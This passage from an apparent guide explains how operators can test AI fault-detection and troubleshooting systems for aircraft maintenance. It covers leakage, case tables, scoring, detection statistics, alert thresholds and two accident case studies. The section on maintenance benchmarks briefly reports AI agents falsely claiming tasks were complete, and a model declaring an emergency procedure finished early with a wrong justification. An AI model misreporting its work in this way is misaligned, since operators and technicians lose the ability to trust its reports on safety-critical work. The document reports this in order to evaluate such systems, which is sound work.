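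Splitting the data by both aircraft and date leaves much of it unused. With three years of data from twelve helicopters, the developer might train on the first two years of eight helicopters and test on the third year of the other four. That uses 16 of the 36 aircraft-years for training and 4 for testing, and leaves 16 unused. If the system will only monitor the helicopters it was trained on, the third year of data from those eight can serve as a separate test by date. Even on those helicopters, a replacement gearbox will be new to the model.

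How much leakage inflates a score depends on the data. To measure the effect, an operator can ask the supplier to train the model twice, once with records split at random between training and test sets and once with different aircraft and dates in each set, and compare the scores. In one published result, Dela Peña's classifier of maintenance cases tended to do worse when it was used at other maintenance stations.

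In the competition described in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026), teams improved their AI agents on 11 known scenarios, and the organisers ran the best entries on 11 hidden ones involving other types of equipment. In the planning part, the average score fell from 54.03 on the known scenarios to 42.73 on the hidden ones. In the execution part, the average hardly changed, but the known and hidden scores were not significantly correlated (−0.13 across 13 teams), and the leader's score fell from 72.73 to 45.45. These figures do not isolate the effect of practising on the known scenarios, since the hidden ones may have been harder. The leader's drop also amounts to only three scenarios, and 13 teams are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. The planning result is still a good reason to distrust scores on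 cases that a developer could practise on.

Related cases also make a test look larger than it is. De Silva and colleagues generated 5,180 of their questions from 118 rules, or about 44 per rule, and a model that got one question on a rule right usually got the others right too. The effective number of independent cases is roughly n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the number of questions, m the number per rule and ρ the correlation within a rule. With a correlation of 0.896, the 5,180 questions are equivalent to only about 130 independent ones. The effective number is similarly reduced when thousands of recordings come from a few gearboxes.

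An operator that buys a finished model may not be able to inspect its training data. It can ask which serial numbers and dates the supplier used, but the safest test cases are ones the supplier has never had, such as strip reports from the operator's own fleet that arrived after the supplier froze the model.

### Missing data, combined faults and cases outside the scope

A test that contains only clean recordings of single faults is too easy. To test how the system handles missing or faulty sensor data, the operator can take a real fault case and delete one channel, freeze it at its last value or delay it. The system should either detect the fault from the remaining data or report that it cannot assess the gearbox. Azzam and Harrison's analysis did not flag a helicopter that worried the line engineer. They attributed this to a lack of valid data records, because the method needed readings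 from four flight conditions.

Wrong configuration data can be as harmful as missing data. A damaged bearing vibrates at a frequency that depends on the shaft speed and on the number and size of its rollers. If the database lists a variant with 12 rollers and the helicopter has one with 13, the software may look for the fault at a frequency about 8% too low. To create a test case for this, testers only need to attach the wrong part number to a real recording.

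Combined faults matter because one can hide another. Azzam and Harrison had to remove the effects of adjustable rotor faults from their vibration data before they could look for other rotor faults. Language models also have difficulty when more than one answer is correct. When Constantinides and colleagues asked questions with two correct options, without telling the models how many to choose, the models chose exactly those two less than 21% of the time.

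In some cases the right answer is to abstain. One AssetOpsBench scenario asks for a forecast of a chiller's energy use, but the chiller was switched off and its power readings were zero for days. The correct response is that there are not enough data. De Silva and colleagues tested abstention by reversing the comparisons in their alarm rules, so that "above" became "below" and the original repair no longer made sense, and by adding "none of the above" as an option. None of the eight models they tested chose that option more than 24.0% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6, which led their main ranking, still chose the original repair in 63.4% of cases. Newer models may do better, but an operator can easily repeat this test with its own alarm rules. *DiagFlowBench* (2026) covers the related problem of how language models handle inputs that depart from the diagnostic procedure.

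A system could pass all such cases by always abstaining. Each therefore needs a matching case in which the data are sufficient and any fault is within scope. If the gearbox in the matching case is faulty, abstaining counts as a missed detection.

### A case table for the gearbox system

The following table shows part of what the invented operator might write before running the test.

| Case | Conditions | Source | Right response |
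|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Variant A, near overhaul, offshore; advanced mast bearing spalling | Past failure with strip report | Alert at least 25 flight hours before the removal deadline |
| 2 | Variant A, mid-life, inland; early epicyclic spalling | Strip report after a removal for another reason | Alert not yet required, but correct if given |
| 3 | Variant B, new; moderate mast bearing spalling | Deliberately damaged bearing on a test rig | Alert |
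| 4 | Variant B, mid-life, offshore; spalling that the chip detector caught | Near miss | Alert before the chip detector's indication |
| 5 | Variant B, near overhaul, inland; high but steady vibration, no damage | Healthy gearbox, opened at overhaul | No alert |
| 6 | Case 1 without oil-debris data for the last 50 hours | Altered copy of a real case | Alert from vibration alone, or notice that the system cannot assess the gearbox |
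| 7 | Case 3 with the part number of variant A | Altered copy of a rig recording | Notice of a configuration mismatch, or a correct alert |
| 8 | Epicyclic spalling together with rotor imbalance | Real fault with simulated imbalance | Alert for the bearing |
| 9 | Cracked gear tooth, healthy bearings | Past failure | No statement that the whole gearbox is healthy |
| 10 | Tail rotor gearbox data, loaded by mistake | Expert-written scenario | Abstain |
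| 11 | Unusual vibration, disputed strip findings | Workshop | Count both ways |

Cases 1 and 6 come from the same gearbox, as do cases 3 and 7, so the operator cannot count either pair as two independent faults. Case 2 prevents an argument about whether an early alert was a false alarm. Case 9 tests the wording on the screen as much as the model, because an analyst could read "gearbox normal" as covering the gear teeth. The operator needs a separate trial to test how analysts and technicians react to the alerts.

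Most rows would need several gearboxes each. The operator should decide on the correct responses before anyone runs the system. It should not show the supplier the cases, since a supplier that knows them may adjust the alert level to fit them.

### Scoring a language-model assistant

A troubleshooting assistant needs the same preparation, with defect reports in place of recordings. Its answers are harder to score because a paragraph of text can be partly right. An operator could use rules like these:

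| What to score | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | The task that the manual prescribes for this defect on this aircraft | A task for another variant, or plausible steps that are in no manual |
| Manual revision | The revision in force on the day of the question | A superseded revision, even if this passage did not change |
| Source | A citation that exists and supports the step | A genuine document that does not contain the step |
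| Unsafe steps | None | Any step that could injure someone or damage the aircraft |
| Warnings | Every warning and caution that applies to the steps given | Any omission |

An answer should fail outright if it includes an unsafe step or omits a warning. Otherwise an assistant could name the right task and cite the right page, but leave out the instruction to depressurise the hydraulic system, and still earn most of the points.

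Common scoring methods are less strict. For open questions in CAMB, Zhang and colleagues give two points if an answer covers the core content of the reference, one if it covers part of it and none otherwise. An answer that covers the core but adds a dangerous step can still earn both points. *Reducing Technician Search Burden* (Ha, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports that its assistant's answers for the Cessna 172 manual had 87.20% semantic similarity to reference answers. Semantic similarity compares general meaning, so two answers that differ only in a torque value can get almost the same score. A high score therefore cannot prove that an answer is safe to follow. Word overlap is even less useful. In one AssetOpsBench set-up, GPT-4.1 completed the most tasks but had the lowest overlap with the reference texts because it wrote more.

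To test the revision rule, the operator can put an old and a new version of a task into the library, with one value changed, and see which the assistant uses. This is easier to check if each retrieved passage shows its document identifier, version and timestamp, as Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues (2025) propose for a particle detector at CERN in *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup*. Under their plan, experts would also retire superseded procedures or mark them obsolete. They have not yet published results, but the idea would suit aircraft manuals well.

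If an assistant can operate software, the test should examine what it does as well as what it writes. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tests models on emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit. Pilots carry out these procedures, but the models' errors would matter just as much in a hangar. The success rates of four models ranged from 12.3% to 58.9%. Some models left out critical steps. In one run, a model read an electrical fire warning and declared the procedure finished on its next turn. Another left the standby battery off while restoring power and gave a plausible but wrong reason.

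### Lessons from the maintenance benchmarks

Most maintenance benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, and small changes to the questions have large effects on scores. When Constantinides and colleagues reordered the options and reworded their questions, the score of OpenAI's o1 fell from 60.4% to 44.2%. De Silva and colleagues tested 29 newer and older models on the full set of 6,690 questions. The best score fell from 73.6% with four options to 59.8% with ten, and no model answered more than 51.5% of the ten-option questions correctly in both the original and an altered wording. An operator should therefore describe each defect to the assistant in several wordings, including the workshop shorthand that caused errors in Jo's search system.

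An acceptance test should also run each case several times, because technicians on different shifts may ask the same question and should all get a correct answer. Patel and colleagues describe a measure for AssetOpsBench under which a task is solved only if the agent succeeds in every one of several attempts. If an assistant is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will be right five times in a row only 59% of the time.

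AssetOpsBench is closer to real work than a quiz is, because the agents have to retrieve sensor data, search work orders and combine the results. GPT-4.1 did best, completing 65% of tasks, but it completed only 38% when the agents were coordinated differently, so an operator has to test the complete product, not just the model inside it. The agents also often claimed to have finished tasks when they had not. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) traces many of the benchmark's failures to problems with data access, including invented equipment identifiers and sensor readings. A simple program can catch these inventions by checking whether every identifier and reading in an answer exists in the operator's records.

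Diagnosis from evidence remains difficult for AI models. Zhang and colleagues turned 50 real troubleshooting cases from the Boeing 737 and Airbus A320 into trees of possible causes and asked models to infer the next branch. The best model scored 58 out of 100. More recently, *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* (McCabe, Lukens and Huang, 2026) tested models on a simulated appliance. The models struggled to identify faults consistently from sensor information alone, but the best ones could reach a successful diagnosis by narrowing down the options step by step. A fair test of a troubleshooting assistant would let it request further checks and would count how many it needs, since every unnecessary check keeps an aircraft on the ground longer.

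Someone also has to mark these answers. *PHM-Bench* (2025), a framework for testing large models on equipment health, combines automated scoring with expert review. Automated scoring often uses another language model as judge, which is quick but needs checking. When Patel and colleagues compared possible judges with four human experts on 40 tasks, GPT-4.1 matched the experts only 69% of the time, so they chose a model that agreed more closely with the experts. A model could reasonably mark the procedure and the citations if the operator checks a sample of its marks, but a qualified technician should read every answer for unsafe steps and missing warnings.

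## Which performance measures matter, and where should the pass mark lie?

Once reviewers have determined the true condition in each case, the operator can count correct alerts, missed detections, false alarms and healthy components that rightly triggered no alert. Most performance measures are ratios of these four counts, and two ratios from the same test can give opposite impressions of a system.

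### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a system checks 10,000 components, 20 of which are faulty. If it detects 90% of the faults and raises a false alarm on 2% of the healthy components, it flags 18 faulty components and about 200 of the 9,980 healthy ones.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Correct alerts / all faults | 18 / 20 = 90% |
| False-alarm rate | False alarms / all healthy components | 200 / 9,980 = 2% |
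| Precision | Correct alerts / all alerts | 18 / 218 = 8% |
| Faults among components without an alert | Missed detections / all components without an alert | 2 / 9,782 = 0.02% |

A precision of 8% means that technicians investigate about 12 alerts for every real fault. The cause is the rarity of faults. There are 499 healthy components for each faulty one, so a small fraction of the healthy ones produces far more alerts than a large fraction of the faulty ones. If π is the share of components with a fault, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

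precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F).

Better detection would hardly improve precision. Even if the system found all 20 faults, precision would rise only to 9%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise it to 47%.

Some suppliers use "false-alarm rate" to mean the share of alerts that are false, which is 92% in this example, not 2%. A buyer should therefore ask for the four counts as well as the percentages. Overall accuracy, the share of all checks the system gets right, is even less informative. The example system gets 98.0% of its checks right, but a system that never raised an alert would get 99.8% right.

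Precision also depends on the share of faulty components in the test set. On a test set with 50 faulty and 50 healthy components, the same system would raise about 45 correct alerts and one false alarm, a precision of 98%. An operator can measure the detection rate on a test set with many faults, but has to calculate precision using the fault rate of its own fleet.

Whether a precision of 8% is good enough depends on what technicians do after an alert. If they inspect a filter for ten minutes, 200 false alarms take about 33 hours of work. If they remove a gearbox each time, the system is unusable. One remedy is to act only when two checks in a row raise an alert. If the errors on the two checks were independent, this rule would leave about 4 false alarms and 16 correct alerts, a precision of 80%. In practice, a badly mounted sensor will probably cause errors on both checks, so the gain is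 smaller. Waiting for the second check also shortens the lead time.

### Lead time and calibration

The useful measure of lead time is the share of faults for which the system gave at least the required lead time, because an average can be misleading. Suppose a system gives lead times of 5, 10, 60, 80 and 95 flight hours on five faults, and the operator needs 25 hours to arrange a gearbox removal. The average is 50 hours, but two of the five alerts come too late, so the detection rate is 60% rather than 100%.

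Many systems also attach a probability to each alert. These probabilities are calibrated if they match how often faults turn up, so about 70% of the components given a 70% chance of a fault should be faulty. To check this, the operator groups cases with similar probabilities and compares each group's average probability with its share of faulty components. If only 40 out of 100 components rated at 70% are faulty, the system is overconfident, and a planner who relies on its figures will remove too many parts.

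A well-calibrated system is not necessarily useful. A system that gave every component in the example a fault probability of 0.2% would be perfectly calibrated but could not distinguish faulty components from healthy ones. The Brier score measures both calibration and the ability to make this distinction. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 for a faulty component and 0 for a healthy one, so lower is better. Because faults are so rare here, even the useless system gets a seemingly excellent score of about 0.002, so a supplier's score is meaningful only when compared with that figure.

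Calibration can also fail when the system moves from the developer's data to the fleet. Suppose half the components in the training data were faulty, and the model gives one component a 90% probability of being faulty, or odds of 9 to 1. In a fleet where 0.2% of components are faulty, the same evidence supports odds of 9 × 0.002/0.998, a probability of only 1.8%. This correction assumes that faulty components look the same in both sets of data, and that healthy components do too, which the operator has to test separately.

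### Measuring a prediction that keeps changing

A system that predicts remaining useful life updates its prediction as it receives more data, so it produces a series of errors for each component. In *Metrics for Offline Evaluation of Prognostic Performance*, Saxena, Celaya and colleagues (2010) argue that averaging these errors is unfair because early predictions have less data and look further ahead, while accuracy matters most near the end of life. The paper, which grew out of a NASA aviation safety programme, proposes measures that track performance over time.

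Take an invented bearing that reaches its limit at flight hour 300. The system makes its first prediction at hour 100.

| Flight hour | True remaining life | Predicted remaining life | Error | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 260 | 60 | 0.70 |
| 150 | 150 | 185 | 35 | 0.77 |
| 200 | 100 | 115 | 15 | 0.85 |
| 250 | 50 | 62 | 12 | 0.76 |
| 280 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 0.50 |

The prognostic horizon is the time from the first prediction within a fixed margin of the true end of life to the end of life. If a component reaches its limit at hour 300, the operator allows an error of 30 hours, and the prediction at hour 200 is the first within that margin, the horizon is 100 hours. Saxena and colleagues define the margin as a fraction α of the time at which the component reaches its limit, here 10% of 300 hours. The margin then depends on when timing starts, so an operator may prefer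 to set it directly in hours. If predictions enter the margin and later leave it, the cautious approach is to count the horizon from the last time they enter.

Alpha-lambda accuracy is stricter than the prognostic horizon because its margin shrinks along with the remaining life. The operator chooses a fraction, λ, of the time between the first prediction and the end of life, and checks whether the prediction at that point lies between (1 − α) and (1 + α) times the true remaining life. With λ = 0.5, the check falls at hour 200, when 100 hours remain. With α = 0.1, the prediction must then lie between 90 and 110 hours, so a prediction of 115 hours fails, even though it met the margin for the prognostic horizon.

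Relative accuracy puts a number on the same idea:

relative accuracy = 1 − |true remaining life − predicted remaining life| / true remaining life.

In the table, the error in hours falls with every prediction, but relative accuracy drops from 0.85 to 0.50 towards the end. At hour 280 the system predicts 30 more hours, so an operator that needs 25 hours to arrange the removal would believe it had 5 hours to spare when it was already 5 hours too late.

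Better systems report a range of possible lifetimes with probabilities. For these, Saxena and colleagues count a prediction as good only if at least a share β of the probability lies within the margin α. They also allow a narrower margin for late predictions than for early ones. They suggest deriving λ from the time needed to deal with the problem, α largely from the cost of acting needlessly, and β from how much risk the operator can accept.

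All these measures require data from components that ran to failure, because the true end of life must be known. Aircraft operators try to remove parts before they fail. They can get run-to-failure data from test rigs and simulations, but field data have biases that no formula removes. The measures also do not account for changes in future load, so a bearing moved to harder flying can fail early even if the model has no fault.

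### A score that punishes lateness

NASA's C-MAPSS engine simulation comes with a score that treats late predictions as worse than early ones. It goes back to Saxena, Goebel and colleagues (2008), in *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation*, and to a prediction contest held that year. Let d be the predicted remaining life minus the true remaining life, in cycles. Each engine then adds a penalty:

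- exp(−d/13) − 1 if the prediction is early (d below 0)
- exp(d/10) − 1 if it is on time or late (d of 0 or more).

The penalty for a prediction 20 cycles early is exp(20/13) − 1, or about 3.7, compared with exp(2) − 1, or about 6.4, for one 20 cycles late. The gap widens with the error, and at 50 cycles the penalties are about 46 for an early prediction and 147 for a late one.

Average error can hide late predictions. If a model predicts 20 cycles early on five engines and 20 cycles late on five others, its average error is zero, but half of its engines would reach their limit before the planned removal. Average absolute error, which ignores the sign, can hide lateness too. It is 10 cycles for a model that is 10 cycles early on each of ten engines, and also for one that is exactly right on eight engines and 50 cycles late on two. The first model has a NASA score of about 12 and the second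 about 295. With a safety margin of 15 cycles, no engines would reach their limit before removal under the first model, but two would under the second.

The NASA score also has weaknesses. It adds up penalties, so it grows with the number of engines, and one extreme error can outweigh a hundred good predictions. The constants 10 and 13 do not reflect any particular airline's costs. The penalty also does not depend on when the system makes the prediction, so a prediction that is 20 cycles late gets the same penalty whether the engine has 200 cycles left or 21.

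Published scores are also hard to compare. Ramasso and Saxena (2014), in *Review and Analysis of Algorithmic Approaches Developed for Prognostics on CMAPSS Dataset*, examined 40 publications that used these simulated engines. Ten reported the NASA score and only two reported the prognostic horizon. More than half used the simplest data set, which has one kind of fault and one operating condition, and many did not clearly explain how they calculated their results. A supplier that advertises a good C-MAPSS score should at least say which data set it used and whether it tested on the complete test set.

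The contest let participants submit predictions for the final 435 engines only once, without seeing the true values. Operators could copy this rule, because a supplier allowed to resubmit until it passes will eventually pass by luck.

An operator can base its own pass mark on a simpler measure than any of these scores, by counting how many components would already have passed their limit if it had removed each one when the system advised. If the system reports a range, the operator might plan by a lifetime that the system predicts 95% of components will exceed, and then check that about 95% of them do.

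### Detection depends on the size of the defect

Inspection tools need another measure, because a crack of 4 mm is much easier to find than one of 0.5 mm. Probability of detection, usually written POD(a), is the chance that an inspection finds a defect of size a. Engineers estimate it from specimens with defects of known size. They record for each defect whether the inspection found it, and fit a curve such as

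POD(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁ ln a))).

The constants b₀ and b₁ set the position and steepness of the curve. With b₀ = 0, b₁ = 3.17 and sizes in millimetres, each doubling of the crack multiplies the odds of finding it by nine:

| Crack length | Probability of detection |
|---|---|
| 0.5 mm | 10% |
| 1 mm | 50% |
| 2 mm | 90% |
| 4 mm | 98.8% |

A single detection rate for this tool would depend mainly on the cracks chosen for the test. A test with equal numbers of 2 mm and 4 mm cracks would give 94%, while one with equal numbers of 0.5 mm and 1 mm cracks would give 30%. Suppliers prefer to quote the smallest crack their tool has ever found, but the largest crack it may miss is more important for safety. Engineers therefore quote the size at which the curve reaches 90%, and often a larger size, known as a90/95, at which they can claim 90% detection with 95% confidence.

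This size helps determine how often to inspect. Suppose cracks take 3,000 flights to grow from 2 mm to a dangerous length, and technicians inspect every 1,000 flights. The tool then has three chances to find each crack, and misses it at most 10% of the time at each inspection. If the misses were independent, it would overlook at most one crack in 1,000. But an image model that misses a crack because of its angle or a reflection may well miss it again at the next inspection, when the camera enters through the same port. Testers should photograph the same defect on several occasions to see how often the model misses it repeatedly.

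EASA's machine-learning guidance includes damage detection in X-ray, ultrasonic and thermographic images among its use cases. An operator would need a separate probability-of-detection curve for each method, material and type of defect. Each curve would need an accompanying false-alarm rate, because a tool could find every crack by marking every image as cracked. For sensors fixed to an aircraft's structure, El Mir and colleagues distinguish outputs equivalent to an inspection report from advisory ones. A system whose output is equivalent to an inspection report should match the probability of detection of the inspection it replaces, at the defect sizes that inspection has to find.

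### How many faults a test needs

In the rare-fault example, the system found 18 of 20 faults, a measured detection rate of 90%. However, a system with a true rate of 72% would do at least this well about 5% of the time, so the test supports a claim, at 95% confidence, that the true rate is at least about 72%.

The calculation is simplest when the system misses nothing. If its true detection rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of finding all n faults is pⁿ. To claim a rate above p with 95% confidence, the operator needs enough faults to make this chance 5% or less:

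n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln p.

For p = 0.9 the formula gives 28.4, so the test needs 29 faults. A system with a true detection rate of 90% would find all 29 only 4.7% of the time (0.9²⁹ = 0.047). For p = 0.95 the formula gives 58.4, so finding 59 out of 59 faults supports a detection rate of 95%.

If the operator is willing to allow one miss, it has to add the chance of exactly one miss, and the condition becomes

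pⁿ + n(1 − p)pⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05.

With p = 0.95, the left side is 5.2% for 92 faults and just under 5% for 93, so a test with one miss needs 93 faults instead of 59.

| Detection rate to support | Faults needed with no misses | Faults needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

The operator has to choose the number of cases and the permitted misses before the test. Suppose it plans 59 cases, sees one miss and then adds 34 more in the hope of passing with 92 out of 93. A system with a true rate of 95% would now have a 7.5% chance of passing, because it gets two opportunities.

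Good systems will also often fail these tests. A system with a true detection rate of 98% would find all 59 faults only 30% of the time, and would pass the 93-case test with at most one miss 44% of the time. A failed test therefore means that the operator lacks the evidence to say that the detection rate is above 95%, but it does not prove that the rate is below 95%.

For a probability-of-detection claim, the 29 defects all have to be close to the size in question. Finding 29 large cracks does not show that the system can find small ones. The 29 defects also have to be separate faults. Recordings of the same fault are so alike that ten recordings from each of six damaged gearboxes do not count as 60 independent cases. With a correlation of 0.5 between recordings from the same gearbox, the effective number of independent cases is about 11, and detecting the fault in all 60 recordings supports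 a detection rate of only 76%. If the system always detects the fault in either all or none of a gearbox's recordings, there are effectively six cases, and the supported rate falls to 61%.

Few operators have 29 gearboxes with confirmed bearing damage. Those with fewer can pool cases with other operators or use rig tests, provided that the damage and the recordings resemble their own. Healthy components are much easier to find, so false-alarm rates take less effort to establish. Testing 149 independent healthy components without a false alarm supports a rate below 2%.

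### Choosing the alert level

The operator has to choose an alert level before it can say whether the system passes, and the choice depends on what each error costs. Let C_F be the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a missed detection. If the system's probabilities are calibrated, an alert is worth raising when the probability of a fault exceeds

C_F / (C_F + C_M).

The cost of a missed detection depends on the safeguards that remain. Suppose a failure in service costs $500,000, and a later inspection catches 98% of the faults that the system misses. The expected cost of a missed detection is then 2% of $500,000, or $10,000. Without the inspection, it is the full $500,000. If each false alarm costs $500, dropping the inspection lowers the fault probability at which raising an alarm breaks even from 4.8% to 0.1%.

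An operator can compare a few alert levels on the same data. The invented figures below are again for 10,000 checks and 20 faults, and exclude the cost of acting on correct alerts.

| Alert level | Missed detections | False alarms | Total cost with later inspection | Total cost without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 1 | 499 | $259,500 | $749,500 |
| Medium | 2 | 200 | $120,000 | $1,100,000 |
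| Strict | 6 | 30 | $75,000 | $3,015,000 |

The strict alert level costs the least while the inspection continues and by far the most once it ends. So an alert level that suits a system used as extra advice may be wrong when the same system is used for maintenance credit. The 98% figure also needs scrutiny, because a fault that hardly affects the vibration may also be hard for an inspector to see.

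Cost calculations work poorly for faults that can kill people. Saxena, Celaya and colleagues note that where a failure may be catastrophic, some false positives may be tolerable but no false negatives are, while elsewhere it can be cheaper to let a component fail now and then. No finite test can prove that a system never misses a fault, but an operator can set a separate minimum detection rate for critical faults. The operator would first rule out every alert level that falls below this minimum, then choose the cheapest of the rest. Without this minimum, a system that detected 95 of 100 faults could pass even if all five it missed were among the ten critical ones.

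The hangar can properly investigate only a limited number of alerts. If meeting the minimum detection rate produces more than that, the operator needs a better system or more staff, because raising the alert level to fit the workload would reduce detection below the safety requirement. After choosing a level, the operator should measure the final results on cases it did not use to choose it, since the level that looks best on one set of cases does so partly by chance.

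### The bearing at East Palestine

American freight railways have had to make this choice for equipment that contains no AI. Hot bearing detectors beside the track measure the temperature of wheel bearings as a train passes. On 3 February 2023 a Norfolk Southern train carrying hazardous materials derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, after a bearing overheated and failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) established what three detectors had measured on the way:

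| Detector | Distance from the previous one | Bearing temperature above the surrounding air |
|---|---|---|
| Sebring | – | 38°F |
| Salem | About 11 miles | 103°F |
| East Palestine | About 19 miles | 253°F |

Norfolk Southern's rules required the crew to stop and inspect a bearing that was at least 170°F hotter than the air, and to remove the car from the train if the difference exceeded 200°F. The reading at Salem produced only a low-priority alert to railway staff who were not on the train. The reading at East Palestine set off a critical alarm, but the bearing was already failing and the train derailed as the crew was slowing it down. An acceptance test should count this case as a missed detection, because the alarm came too late for anyone to act on it.

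The NTSB found that these detectors are likely to give misleadingly low temperatures because they are designed to measure the outside of the bearing, which can be much cooler than the inside. In the NTSB's view, this limitation, the railway's procedures and the distance between detectors together left the crew without adequate warning. A threshold that seems reasonable for a bearing's true temperature can therefore be too high for the detector's reading. The distance to the next detector determines how much lead time an alert has to provide.

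The industry has since lowered one threshold, according to *Freight Rail Safety Actions Since East Palestine* by the Association of American Railroads, which represents the freight railways. Since July 2025, a car has had to leave service at a detector reading of 170°F instead of 200°F if the railway confirms that the bearing is hotter than others. The association says this improves early detection without excessive false positives, which can occur because sunny weather also heats sound bearings. But the reading at Salem was 103°F, so the lower limit alone would not have stopped this train there. Another part of the rule applies when a bearing is 95°F hotter than its partner on the same axle, and whether that would have helped depends on how warm the partner was.

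A rule based on the trend might have done better. Between Sebring and Salem the bearing warmed by 65°F in 11 miles. At that rate it would have reached about 215°F at the next detector, above the critical level. A month after the accident, the Federal Railroad Administration's *Safety Advisory 2023-01* (2023) urged railways to consider real-time trend analysis. The agency's *Second Supplement to Safety Advisory 2023-01* (2024) stressed this again and also suggested combining data from different kinds of trackside detector. The accident shows that the old rule could miss a failing bearing, but not how often a trend rule would raise false alarms. Before adopting such a rule, a railway would have to run it on ordinary traffic and count how many sound bearings also warm by 65°F between two detectors.

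The FRA also supports stricter treatment where the consequences are worse. As *Trains* reported in *FRA makes safety recommendations for hotbox detector warnings*, the agency considers it "likely not appropriate" for a train carrying hazardous materials to continue without restrictions after a hot bearing alert. It adds that the bearings are sealed and often show no visible signs of overheating, so a crew that stops and finds nothing wrong has not shown that the alert was false. The FRA's advice is not binding, and the agency does not regulate the detectors.

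### A fixed pass mark or "no worse than today"?

An operator can require a fixed result, such as 90% detection, or it can require the system to do no worse than current practice. A fixed mark is clear and does not depend on how good current inspections are, but it can rule out an improvement. If technicians now find 70% of a certain kind of crack, a system that finds 85% would fail a 90% mark, and the operator would keep the worse method.

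Comparing the AI with current practice avoids this problem but creates others. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that the human or automated systems used for comparison often never had formal certification. An argument that the AI is "no worse than baseline" then rests on statistical inference and can be no more reassuring than the baseline. In maintenance, the detection rate of an existing inspection may be unknown, because nobody looks for the cracks it missed. The operator has to test both methods on the same components, and use a more thorough examination to establish which components are cracked.

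Suppose such a trial includes 100 independent faults. The current inspection and the AI system each find 80 of them. Both methods find the same 68, each finds 12 that the other misses, and both miss 8. The scores are equal, but if the AI system replaced the inspection, it would miss 12 faults that technicians now catch, and those could be the dangerous ones. Using both methods would find 92.

Equal scores also leave considerable uncertainty. Only the 24 faults on which the methods disagree provide evidence of which is better. With this many disagreements, the AI system's true detection rate could still be about 8 percentage points lower than the other method's at 95% confidence. "No worse" therefore needs a margin, fixed in advance, such as "at most 5 points lower". The system in this trial would fail that criterion despite its equal score. Losses within the margin can also add up. If the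 operator accepts a 2-point loss with each new system and always compares it with the previous one, five replacements could reduce detection from 90% to 80%.

For safety-critical equipment, it seems best to set a fixed minimum for each critical fault and to compare the system with current practice for everything else. The fixed minimum prevents a poor system from passing just because current inspections are also poor. The comparison keeps the operator from adopting a system that misses faults current inspections already find.

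The amount of evidence limits what the operator may do with a system that passes. Suppose the helicopter operator with the gearbox system has 12 independent cases of advanced bearing damage, and the system detects all 12 in time. This supports a detection rate of at least 78% at 95% confidence. That is a reasonable basis for adding the alerts to the existing inspections, where the main drawback is false alarms. Despite the perfect score, it is too little evidence to justify dropping an inspection that finds 90% of such damage.

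## How are technicians and the system tested together before full use?

On 28 December 2016 a Sikorsky S-92A helicopter, registration G-WNSR, lost yaw control just above an unmanned gas platform in the North Sea. It hit the deck, turned through about 180° and stopped near the edge. The nine passengers and two pilots were unhurt, but if control had failed earlier in the flight, the helicopter would probably have come down in the sea. A bearing in the tail rotor's control mechanism had broken up. The health and usage monitoring system (HUMS), which contained no AI, had recorded abnormal vibration from that bearing the day before.

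The *Report on the accident to Sikorsky S-92A, G-WNSR* (2018), by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), attributes the failure to act on the readings mainly to the design of the software that displayed them. An engineer then forgot to follow up something that had made him uneasy.

### What the engineers saw

On the evening of 27 December, a licensed engineer, "Engineer A" in the report, loaded the day's data onto a computer at the operator's base in Aberdeen. The main HUMS program showed everything in green. He then opened a separate set of tools, one of which charted the vibration energy of the tail gearbox bearings as a multiple of the helicopter's baseline. The alert limit was 1.75, and the highest reading that day was just over 17.

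A reading almost ten times the limit was easy to miss because the chart scaled automatically to fit all the data since the gearbox's last maintenance, 82 days earlier. The two largest readings came in the last hour of that period, so they were barely visible at the right-hand edge. The only obvious sign was that the red limit line, normally near the top of the chart, had moved close to the bottom. The main program listed readings above their limits, but in the separate tools users had to find them by eye.

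Engineer A had never seen a reading above the limit, but he knew that the chart rescaled itself. He asked a colleague, Engineer B, to look. Both suspected a high reading and tried to zoom in on it. In the main program, a user could zoom in by dragging the mouse down and to the right or up and to the right. In the separate tools, dragging up and to the right zoomed out. The user guide and the training taught only the first method and did not mention the difference. When the chart would not enlarge, they concluded that the software had a glitch. The AAIB thinks the engineers' discussion reinforced the mistake.

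Engineer A was still uncomfortable and intended to tell his supervisor. He then spent the evening on other maintenance, and by the time he completed the paperwork he had forgotten. The AAIB believes that going home earlier in the shift to meet the police about an attempted break-in also distracted him.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 December, after 6.9 hours of operation | First reading above the limit |
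| 3.5 operating hours later | Return to Aberdeen, where engineers can download the data |
| About 23:45 | Engineer A releases the helicopter |
| 28 December, 07:22–08:20 | First flight; nine of twelve readings are above the limit |
| 08:42 | The helicopter yaws 45° on take-off; the pilots blame the wind and continue |
| 08:47 | Loss of control at the next platform |
| 13:11 | The operator's HUMS specialists in Norway call Aberdeen about the previous day's readings |

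An acceptance test that replayed this recording to the software alone would have counted a correct detection about four flying hours before the failure. The weakness appears only when someone has to use the real screen, which shows 82 days of history, to decide whether a helicopter may fly.

Sikorsky already had a newer program that opened with a summary of every reading above its limit, so engineers did not have to zoom in to find one. The operator had been trying it out since 2015, but its engineers kept using the old program until Sikorsky issued the necessary maintenance manual revisions in March 2017.

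### The recommendations and their fate

The AAIB made two recommendations to EASA, both about getting vibration data to people sooner. The AAIB's record of the responses, *Sikorsky S-92A, G-WNSR* (updated on 16 January 2026), lists both as closed.

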